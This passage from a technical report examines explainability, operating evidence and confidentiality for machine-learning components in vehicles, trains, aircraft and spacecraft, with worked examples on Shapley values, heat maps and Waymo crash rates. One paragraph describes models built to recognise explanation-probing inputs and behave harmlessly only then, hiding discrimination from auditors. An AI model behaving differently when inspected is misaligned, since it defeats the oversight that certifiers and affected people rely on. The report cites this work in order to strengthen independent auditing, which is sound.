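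ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, leaves the developer and the assessor to decide what role explanations should play. Explanations are most likely to help when engineers are tracing a failed test to its cause. The ECSS machine learning handbook is not binding, so a spacecraft customer who wants explanations must require them in the contract.

In rail, engineers already use explanations of single outputs for functions that are not safety-critical. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues mention software that recognises trackside signals or finds defects in wheel treads. They also describe a newer use, finding the root cause of an incident.

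### What a pilot, controller or driver needs

The need for an explanation during operation depends on how much the system changes a person's job. For the lowest AI level that involves a user, EASA asks for nothing beyond the existing rules on cockpit displays. Its example of this level is an improved traffic display. A traffic detector such as PilotEye might therefore gain approval without giving the pilot any explanation, since the pilot can check its detections by looking out of the window.

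When a system recommends a diversion airport, the pilot has to judge the recommendation. EASA suggests that the explanation could cover the system's goal, the conditions it took into account, the sources of its data, and any trade-off between safety and cost. For example, it might show that the crosswind at the nearest airport is too strong and that landing at the recommended one would leave 40 minutes of fuel.

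How much detail an explanation gives should depend on the user's expertise and the time available. A pilot with ten seconds to act can't use a long explanation, but may be unable to judge the advice from a very short one. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know beforehand, because the drag affects the aircraft's performance. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. Pilots can also learn some of it in training and use it later to interpret the system's behaviour, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

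EASA also expects applicants to ensure that each explanation is valid. This is probably its most important requirement for operation, but Issue 02 states it in one sentence and suggests no way to meet it. The guidance on how to word explanations, how much detail to include and when to present them is much fuller. An applicant could therefore design an excellent display for explanations that nobody has shown to be correct.

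### What an investigator needs

After an accident, investigators first need to know what the system did. EASA asks for a recording that starts automatically before or when the system begins to operate and continues until it stops. The recording must contain enough information to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to identify any breakdown in communication between the system and its user. This may require images of what the user did at the controls. For an airborne system, the memory must survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. Investigators also need software to convert the data into a readable form.

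The same recordings can help an airline monitor how its crews use the system and help the manufacturer detect drift in the inputs. Neither purpose requires a crash-protected recorder.

EPSF, the French rail authority, expects investigators to be able to rerun the same model on the recorded images. This lets them test possible causes of an error, although the rerun alone doesn't explain it. For example, if the model missed a person holding an umbrella, they could remove the umbrella from the images and run the model again. If it then detects the person, the umbrella contributed to the miss.

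A log alone would not satisfy EPSF's separate requirement that users and investigators be able to judge the outputs critically.

### Demands that logs and documents can meet

Six of EASA's nine objectives for development explainability concern confidence scores, monitoring or recording, and engineers can meet those six without knowing how the network works inside. The table sorts the main demands in the same way.

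| Demand | What can meet it | Does it need insight into the network? |
|---|---|---|
| State the system's purpose and limits | A manual with the ODD and test results | No |
| Reconstruct what happened | Recorded inputs and outputs, and a stored copy of the model | No |
| Warn the user when conditions leave the ODD | A monitor and a trained response | No |
| Indicate confidence in an output | A score that engineers have checked against test results | No |
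| Let the user judge a recommendation | The relevant facts, such as wind and fuel | Only if the user cannot check the facts independently |
| Find unintended behaviour | Targeted tests, guided by explanation methods | Usually |
| Show that an explanation is valid | A comparison of the explanation with the model's behaviour | Yes |

In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) takes a similarly broad view, treating transparency and explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. Much of that information belongs in a manual. A developer who calls a system "explainable" may therefore have provided anything from a good user guide to a detailed analysis of its neural network, and an assessor has to establish which.

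### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a model's output among its inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members, and the software SHAP applies them to machine learning.

Suppose a model gives a train's wheel bearing a risk score based on its temperature and vibration. An average bearing scores 10, and this one scores 60. To find out what each measurement contributes, the software also calculates the score with only one of them known:

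| Known measurements | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Temperature only | 30 |
| Vibration only | 20 |
| Both | 60 |

If the software adds temperature first, the score rises by 20, from 10 to 30. If it adds temperature after vibration, the score rises by 40, from 20 to 60. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

temperature: ½ · (30 − 10) + ½ · (60 − 20) = 30

vibration: ½ · (20 − 10) + ½ · (60 − 30) = 20

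Together they account for the whole rise of 50. With more inputs, the full calculation averages over every possible order. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations of known and unknown values, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

Values for many cases can also show how the model behaves overall. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reproduce an analysis of a model that uses nine inputs to predict whether a passenger will take an express or a local train. The analysis shows that longer trips make the model more likely to predict the express.

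It is difficult to decide how to represent an "unknown" input, because the model requires a number for every input. Many programs substitute values from other cases, as if the inputs were independent. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that when inputs are correlated, the result is likely to misrepresent the model.

A bearing with two temperature sensors shows why. Let x₁ and x₂ be their readings in degrees above normal, and suppose a model has learned this formula:

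score = x₁ + x₁ · (x₁ − x₂)

While the sensors agree, the second term is zero and the score is the temperature, so a bearing that is 10 degrees too hot scores 10. If the software replaces an unknown reading with the normal value of zero, it gets a score of 110 with only the first reading known and 0 with only the second. The Shapley values are then +60 for the first sensor and −50 for the second. Both values depend on scores for a bearing whose sensors disagree by 10 degrees, a case that may never have occurred. They could help an engineer who is worried about a faulty sensor, but would mislead a maintenance worker who wants to know why this bearing needs attention.

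The software could instead fill in the reading that normally accompanies the known one. Each sensor alone then gives a score of 10, and each gets a Shapley value of 5. However, a model that ignored the second sensor would get the same values, so the engineer could not tell whether the model uses that sensor.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, compared several versions on simulated data for which they knew the correct values of this second kind. The common version, which assumes that features are independent, became less accurate as the correlation between features increased, and methods that modelled the correlation did better. Such correlations are common in transport data, for example among speed, altitude and engine power.

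Developers could also exploit the unrealistic inputs that explanation software generates to hide how a model behaves. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by race or sex on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when they detected such inputs. The explanations could then hide the discrimination. A certifier who receives explanations from a developer therefore has a reason to run the explanation software independently, on the model that will go into service.

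### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to an output. One common method, Grad-CAM, starts from a late layer of the network, which contains many small maps. Each map shows where in the image a certain pattern appears. The software calculates how much the score for "person" would rise if the values in each map rose slightly, and uses the average as that map's weight. It then adds the weighted maps and discards negative values:

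heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

Aₖ is map number k and αₖ is its weight. Suppose two maps have weights of 2 and −1. Where their values are 0.9 and 0.1, the heat map shows 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. Where their values are 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is −0.4, which the heat map shows as zero.

These heat maps are coarse. In an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 30 degrees, an adult 300 metres away is about 20 pixels tall and 6 wide. In some common networks, each cell of the map covers 32 by 32 pixels, or nearly 3 by 3 metres at that distance. The engineers could not tell from the map whether the network used the person or the signal post beside them.

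A heat map shows which part of an image the network relied on, but not what it used there. In one example from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, a classifier recognises a train and the heat map highlights the bogie, the frame that holds the wheels. The network might have used the shape of the wheels, the dark colour or the rail underneath. Engineers would have to alter each in turn to find out.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the best-known test of heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a heat map that depends on the learning should change. Grad-CAM and simple gradient maps did change, but two other popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same pictures even after several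 upper layers had become random.

Those pictures looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produces similar pictures. A person who sees a dog's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the dog, even though the picture would look much the same for a network that could recognise nothing.

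Later work has made the test look less decisive. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that strong signals from the lower layers tend to remain strong after the upper layers are randomized. A correct heat map could therefore change little, so the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods. A heat map that doesn't change at all is still suspect, but a change shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and it could still highlight the wrong area.

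### Counterfactuals and readable models

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose a simple bearing model calculates 2 × temperature + vibration and raises an alarm above 100. A bearing with a temperature of 40 and a vibration of 30 scores 110, which raises the alarm. The alarm would stop if the temperature were 5 lower or the vibration 10 lower. Engineers can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input, so it is easier to verify than a heat map.

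A counterfactual explanation describes only the model. For example, cooling the sensor would stop a bearing alarm without repairing the bearing. An input can also have many counterfactuals, and the software may report one that is impossible in practice. For images, the smallest change that alters the model's output is often an adversarial one that means nothing to a person. Developers therefore have to restrict the search to changes people recognise, such as a different coat or less glare.

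Another approach is to use a model that people can read in full, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a weighted sum. In the bearing alarm, the weights of 2 and 1 are the explanation, and a reviewer can check them against what engineers know about bearings. These models become harder to read as they grow, since a decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endings.

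Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* makes a related distinction between simple and complex AI built from written rules. Simple rule-based systems are already in certified products and suit conventional verification. Complex reasoning systems with many layers of knowledge are harder to verify, and Thales expects them to need new qualification methods, as neural networks do.

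### Do explanations improve decisions?

A good explanation should help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. These two effects need to be measured separately. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, its users accept 80 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, so they make 86 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 88 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones, so they make 89 correct decisions. Users make slightly more correct decisions overall, but they accept more than twice as many wrong recommendations.

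*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) reports a NASA experiment in which 12 airline-qualified pilots were asked to divert several aircraft under time pressure. A planner recommended an airport for each aircraft. Depending on the scenario, the pilots saw only the recommendation and basic facts, a risk rating as well, or also the reasons for the rating. With more explanation, they trusted the planner more and were less likely to check its recommendations. That saves time when the planner is right, but it weakens the human check that the safety case may depend on.

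Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) found a better result in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Their participants directed unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that was wrong in three of every eight missions. When the agent showed more of its reasoning, participants judged better when to follow it and took no longer to decide. The agent erred because it lacked information that participants had, such as the commander's intentions, so they could check its reasoning against what they knew. Explanations probably help most when the user has knowledge that the system lacks. A driver learns much less from a heat map of a scene already visible through the windscreen.

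In cars, both the content and the timing of explanations affect how people respond. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) tested 64 drivers in a simulator with automatic braking. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and preferred the message. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings. *Look who's talking now!* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested 32 people in a simulated self-driving car. They trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it explained them afterwards. Because the car did the driving, the experiment could not show whether explanations improve safety.

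Europe's SESAR research programme has funded several projects on how air traffic controllers respond to automated advice. In one of them, MUFASA, researchers recorded how 16 controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft (Hilburn, Westin and Borst, *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, 2014). In a later session, the controllers received advice that seemed to come from a computer. Some of it was a disguised replay of their own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often and more quickly. Acceptance can therefore depend on familiarity, even when both solutions are safe.

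Two later SESAR projects built on this question. MAHALO varied how closely the advice matched a controller's own style and, separately, how much the display revealed about the advice. This lets researchers distinguish the effect of familiar advice from the effect of an explanation. ARTIMATION compared ways of presenting a solution to a conflict, including the solution alone, a heat map and a step-by-step account.

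The pilot, vehicle-operator and driver experiments all used explanations from scripted or conventional systems, so the explanations were generally true. Heat maps or Shapley values from a neural network may not be true. If explanations make pilots check less, a convincing but false explanation could be worse than no explanation.

### SAFEXPLAIN

The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN (2022–2025) tried to combine explainability with functional safety in cars, trains and spacecraft. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, one of the partners, the project aimed to make networks transparent enough for engineers to explain why the networks meet safety requirements and whether a given prediction can be trusted. It also aimed to develop "safety patterns", standard designs that add more safeguards as a system relies more heavily on its network. NavInfo Europe handled the car case, IKERLAN the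 train case and the Italian company AIKO the space case. The plan also included reviews by certification specialists, some from outside the project.

AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes the space case, in which one spacecraft approaches another and a network estimates the target's position and orientation from greyscale images. The safety pattern adds redundancy, diagnostics and a supervising function. In a live simulation, the team added sensor noise, delayed the images and altered the model. AIKO reports that the diagnostics detected every anomaly while a safety module kept assessing whether docking was feasible.

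AIKO says the demonstration proves that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality", but the account does not fully support that claim. It omits the number of trials and the false-alarm rate, and the team chose the anomalies itself. Detecting these anomalies is also closer to runtime monitoring than to explanation. For example, a program can detect a delayed image from its time stamp without examining the network. The project's broad use of "explain" is legitimate, since a crew or controller may mainly need to know whether to trust an output, but this kind of monitor does not show why the network made a particular error.

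### Can an explanation support a safety claim?

Some researchers, including Cynthia Rudin in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), argue that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. For example, if a simple set of rules agrees with a train's camera network on 99% of images, it is wrong about the network on the other 1%, and the engineers would not know which images those are.

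Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reach the same conclusion for railways. They consider a model that is interpretable by design the only safe way, for now, to get a trustworthy explanation, because explanations produced after training may not match the model's reasoning. This argument is strong for models with a few meaningful inputs, such as the bearing alarm. Rudin argues that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones on such data, so a developer who chooses a neural network should have to show what benefit it brings. The argument is much weaker for cameras, because nobody has a readable model that detects pedestrians well enough. Readable rules can also be wrong, so they need tests too.

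Others value explanations produced after training as a tool for debugging. Thales, for example, lists explainability analysis as one verification activity among several, alongside robustness tests and checks of ODD coverage. Suppose heat maps suggest that a train's detector recognises track workers by their orange jackets. The engineers photograph people with and without jackets and find that the network misses 1% of those with jackets and 12% of those without. The heat map doesn't have to be correct, because the measured miss rates go into the safety case and a false lead only wastes some testing time. The main risk is that engineers see a plausible heat map and skip the test. Explanations can also reveal information about the training data, which limits who should receive them.

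In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argued that good evidence of performance makes explanation secondary in medicine, noting that doctors have long used effective drugs without knowing how they work. EASA partly agrees. It treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers "impractical" without the confidence that learning assurance provides.

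The comparison with drugs has limits in transport because performance evidence falls well short of what the strictest integrity levels require and covers only the conditions tested. The runway camera that detected beacons rather than vehicles would have passed its tests. An explanation could reveal that weakness before a van with its beacon off drove onto a runway. The debugging view therefore fits camera networks best. The safety claim depends on tests and system design, and explanations help engineers decide what else to test.

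## Evidence from operation, trials and practitioners

An operating record shows how a learned component has behaved in service, which tests, proofs and explanations help engineers predict. Only road vehicles have a large record. According to Waymo's safety website, the company's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by June 2026. In the other sectors, learned components are mostly used for less critical tasks or are still in trials.

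| Sector | What learned components do | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Detect other road users for driverless taxis and predict their movements | ASIL D for a missed pedestrian, in the earlier taxi example |
| Rail | Help with inspection and maintenance | No SIL function |
| Aircraft | Detect traffic and estimate a helicopter's weight, in systems under development or certification | DAL C, sought or assumed |
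| Spacecraft | Select and analyse images on board | Low where an error costs only data |

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report their automated vehicles' crashes but not their mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore can't calculate crash rates for the other fleets.

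*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places and at the same times, and covers 127 million miles to September 2025. Waymo's researchers wrote it, and Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, a reprint of a company blog post, reports that *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted it after peer review. An earlier paper in the same journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars did not have significantly more crashes of any type than human drivers.

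*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint that has not completed peer review, is the main outside check. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding motorways.

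| Study | Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues | Any injury | 82% (77–88%) |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Airbag deployment | 86% (80–93%) |
| Scanlon and colleagues | Serious or fatal injury | 90% (78–100%) |
| Kusano and colleagues | Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 96% (87–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | Any that a person would probably report to the police | 68% (60–75%) |

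The IIHS result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to count. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would be 7.4 per million miles, about 80% higher than the human rate. Counting them all would be unfair to Waymo, but the researchers may have excluded too many. The reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the incidents the researchers judged too minor. Adding back that share of Waymo's excluded incidents would raise its rate to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

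Some of the detailed results are based on very few crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure comes from only two crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but the confidence interval for that figure includes zero.

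*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it could include every operator. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This is consistent with the rate studies, but a smaller share does not by itself mean fewer crashes per mile. A language model classified the crash descriptions, and its crash types matched the coded data in only 74% of the cases Jang could check. Correcting for its errors strengthened the single-vehicle result, but the result for turning vehicles is less certain because the coded data could not directly confirm it.

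### Choosing the human benchmark

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the benchmark for human drivers in the San Francisco area at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be riskier. Waymo's own rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark and 47% below the IIHS benchmark. The 47% figure understates Waymo's advantage because it compares all of Waymo's reported injury crashes with only those that human drivers reported to the police. Waymo's cars do better on both benchmarks, but the size of their advantage is much less certain than the narrow confidence intervals suggest.

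Adjusting for time of day has a similar effect. Scanlon and colleagues found that human drivers who drove at the same times and places as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 69–75% instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable for estimating how much robotaxis improve on existing traffic. But late-night traffic includes more drunk and tired drivers, so the result does not show how a robotaxi compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

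*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving the latest generation of cars. Newer cars are a stricter benchmark because many can brake automatically, but the two reductions are similar, so better vehicle equipment explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

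Empty vehicles also explain part of the difference in injuries. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison caused an injury, against 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Avoiding injuries because cars are empty is a real benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving.

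### Failures that crash rates can miss

In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier path, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. A test that counted only detections would have missed this fault.

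US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped briefly near such a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* NHTSA opened an investigation, although there had been no collision. The Independent's *Waymo now under federal investigation* (2025) reported that NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet had driven 100 million miles.

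Waymo updated its software by 17 November and issued a recall in December. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had recorded 20 illegal passes of school buses by 1 December, including some after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents had happened after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

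Human error contributed to one of these incidents. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The car had correctly referred an uncertain situation to a person, so the safety case has to cover the assistant's error rate as well as the network's.

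When CBS News asked about the investigation, Waymo cited its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. That figure may be right, but it does not measure illegal passing of stopped buses, because most such passes injure no one. Assessing this behaviour requires counting how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how many they passed illegally, with the same figures for human drivers.

The NTSB is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. She ran into the road between two vehicles in a queue, and the car braked from 17 mph but still hit her, causing minor injuries. At that speed, a car that begins braking after half a second and slows by 7 metres per second each second needs about 8 metres to stop. If she appeared closer than that, better detection could not have prevented the collision, but a lower speed past the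 queue might have. The preliminary findings do not establish whether she was that close.

### Deaths and software updates

Waymo's record is long enough to measure frequent events well. Its injury rate of 0.67 per million miles implies about 180 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. Fatal crashes are much rarer. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million. Waymo had none in its first 50 million miles, but drivers with the average human rate would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. By the 3/n rule, Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is no higher than the human one.

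Waymo has now driven twice that distance, but the main figures on its website combine fatal crashes with those causing serious injury. They imply about three such crashes, against 58 for human drivers. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If none of Waymo's three was fatal, that would be good evidence of a lower death rate, but if all three were, the difference could easily be chance.

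The record is also far too short to demonstrate the strictest integrity levels. At an assumed average of 15 mph, 271.3 million miles would take 18 million hours. Even with no serious crashes, that many hours could not support a claimed crash rate below about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The usual limit for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems is more than 100 times stricter.

Software updates make the problem harder, because most of the miles come from earlier versions. Waymo had reached 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so its fleet drove nearly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If an update to the whole fleet doubled the injury-crash rate, the expected number of injury crashes in the first week would rise from 2.6 to 5.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over ten weeks, the expected number would rise from 26 to 52, and the change would be clear. Serious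 crashes happen only about once every 23 weeks at that mileage, so an increase in those could take many weeks to detect. Each update therefore needs its own tests before release, however good the fleet's past record.

### Metros and main lines

The long record of driverless metros provides little evidence about learned perception, because their trains do not need to read signals, and fences, tunnels and platform doors keep people off the track. Evidence for open main lines has to come from trials and simulations.

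*Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), from a research group at the University of York, includes a test of signal detection. British drivers need to see a signal four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means 220 to 440 metres away. The group trained a detector on OSDaR23, a public set of railway images, and tested it on images of green signals 400 metres away. The detector made no valid detections. If the camera covered 30 degrees, a light 20 centimetres wide would have filled only about two pixels. This was an informal check of one detector, trained on images mainly meant for detecting obstacles and track, so better data or a zoom lens might change the result.

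The group also tried to predict a driver's next use of the power and brake controls in 25 runs of a train simulator. A railway professional adjusted the model to give more weight to the measurements that mattered at each stage of the journey. While the train was cruising, the adjustment raised accuracy from 65–75% to about 80%, and adding the driver's previous action raised it to about 90%. The group has struggled to repeat the second improvement outside the simulator. Predicting a driver's actions accurately is also not the same as driving safely, because average accuracy does not distinguish a harmless delay from a missed brake application.

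Operating data can at least provide a human standard for judging how reliably a machine stops at signals. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025), the York group's earlier interview study, cites a rate of 1 in 43,000 for passenger-train drivers passing a stop signal without permission. If that means one error per 43,000 red signals, a machine would have to stop at about 129,000 varied red signals without an error to show that it was at least as reliable. This is a large trial, but a fleet could complete it far sooner than a trial designed to measure rare collisions.

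### What railway professionals say

Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight current and former British railway workers to find out whether methods from driverless cars would transfer to trains. They recruited passenger and freight drivers, trainers, route designers and union safety staff through the train drivers' union ASLEF. The video interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes and covered the future of the industry, the causes of accidents, each person's work and how they would define railway safety.

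Every participant considered driving a train fundamentally different from driving a car. Two pointed out that a car driver can react to signals as they appear, whereas a train driver must know the locations of signals, level crossings and stations kilometres in advance. Learning a new route can take weeks or months. The participants had little desire to remove drivers and did not think the industry was ready to do so. They were more positive about assisting drivers, for example with displays that help them read signs and signals.

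Views on whether car technology would transfer to trains were mixed. Hunter and colleagues concluded that it can guide work on trains but needs adapting, and that automation also has to account for signallers, guards, maintenance and weather. A train's detector could use a detailed map of the route to look for each signal where it should be, whereas a car's detector can treat each junction as new. Engineers would then have to show that the train's map was correct and up to date.

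In the interviews, drivers and route designers tended to regard a line as safe because it had run for a long time with few casualties. A new line or a new detector has no such history to use as evidence. One union safety officer added that stopping trains has its own risk, because some passengers will travel by car instead. A monitor that stops trains too often could therefore cause harm that the railway's accident records would not include.

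The study is useful mainly for describing what drivers do. Its eight participants came from one country and were recruited through one union, so they cannot represent the industry, and two of them were interviewed together. A drivers' union has an interest in keeping drivers, and the train maker Siemens Mobility, which supported the research, has an interest in automation. The participants' listed experience did not include machine learning, so their doubts are not evidence of how well a modern neural network detects obstacles or signals.

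### Flight and orbital trials

Luettig and colleagues found no AI components in commercial aircraft in 2024, so most evidence from aviation comes from trials. In its ATTOL project, which ended in 2020, Airbus used cameras and image recognition to taxi, take off and land an airliner automatically. About 450 of the project's more than 500 test flights were to collect video. Six flights, with five take-offs and landings each, tested the automatic functions. These tests showed that automatic landing with cameras was possible. They were too few to show that it was safe enough for passengers, because even thirty successful landings would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 10%, by the 3/n rule.

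The PilotEye traffic detector is closer to routine use, although it was still undergoing certification in October 2025. For their helicopter weight estimator, Valot and colleagues used recorded data from Airbus helicopters already in service, which lets engineers test a model on real flights without influencing the crew. The team requires at least 99% confidence that the average error in service will be within 5% of the test result, so an average error of 300 kilograms in testing could rise to no more than 315 in service. However, recorded data cannot show how pilots would respond to a wrong estimate in flight.

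Space agencies have used learned functions in orbit where mistakes do little harm. In 2020, ESA launched Φ-sat-1, an experiment in which a neural network on a small satellite identified cloudy images so that the satellite need not send them to Earth. Φ-sat-2 followed in 2024 with several AI applications, including ship and wildfire detection. An error might lose a useful image or raise a false alarm, but the satellite's power, communications and attitude control do not depend on the network. This makes such functions much easier for a mission owner to accept than a learned landing system. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, it used camera images to choose a safe site, but it matched them to a stored map with conventional algorithms rather than learned ones.

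### Where operating evidence comes from

Operating evidence exists mostly where regulators allowed use before full proof of safety. US carmakers do not need federal approval before they sell a vehicle, so Waymo could build a record on public roads. A learned system for landing airliners has no comparable record because EASA will not allow it into service without stronger evidence. The lack of a record is not evidence that such a system would be less safe.

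The best robotaxi statistics are also selective, because they describe Waymo, the company that stayed in business and chose to publish its mileage. A car from its competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Cruise stopped driverless operations that October. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were probably serious enough to report to the police, but they could not calculate a rate because Cruise had not published suitable mileage figures. Waymo also chooses where to drive. Quartz (2026) noted that its cars use only urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo says that the cities in its data have little snow.

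A railway could collect evidence before approval by running a detector alongside a human driver, with no connection to the brakes. If a dangerous obstacle appears once in 10,000 hours, 600 trains each running 5,000 hours a year would meet about 300 obstacles annually. If the detector missed none of them, this would support the 1% failure rate allowed in the German project safe.trAIn. The railway would need another way to find obstacles that both the detector and the driver missed, such as track inspections and collision reports.

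## What must stay confidential, and what trained models give away

Much of the evidence for a learned component contains information that someone wants to keep private. Video from a train shows people beside the track, an airline's records show its crews' mistakes, and a list of failed tests would help an attacker. The trained model also contains traces of its training data. Researchers have detected whether a particular image was in a training set, reconstructed recognisable faces and read a network's weights from the computer that ran it. Most of them had far more access than a sealed computer in a train or aircraft allows, but sealing the computer largely stops protecting the model once someone has the computer or a copy of the weights.

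### What needs protecting, and from whom

| Asset | Who should not have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Video of streets, stations and drivers' cabs | Anyone without a legitimate need, sometimes including the driver's manager | It shows faces, number plates and how people behave at work |
| Flight and maintenance records | The public, competitors, and managers looking for someone to punish | Crews and mechanics report fewer problems if the records can harm them |
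| Defence and export-controlled data | Foreign companies and citizens without a licence | The same technology may serve weapons |
| Model weights and training code | Competitors and attackers | They are expensive to develop, and they make attacks easier to design |
| Records of a model's weaknesses | Attackers | They show which conditions make the model fail |

Removing names does not always protect people. A flight record without the pilots' names still identifies them to anyone who has the flight number, the date and the crew roster.

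Companies that work together can also threaten each other's confidentiality. An engine maker might have a good fault-prediction model but need records from several airlines to train it. The airlines don't want to show their records to the maker or to one another, and the maker doesn't want to hand over its model. Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, describe this conflict and assume that any participant may secretly cooperate with another. They also consider the possibility that a model owner writes training code that leaks private data, for instance by copying it to outside storage. An airline would not detect such a leak if it checked only the finished model's accuracy.

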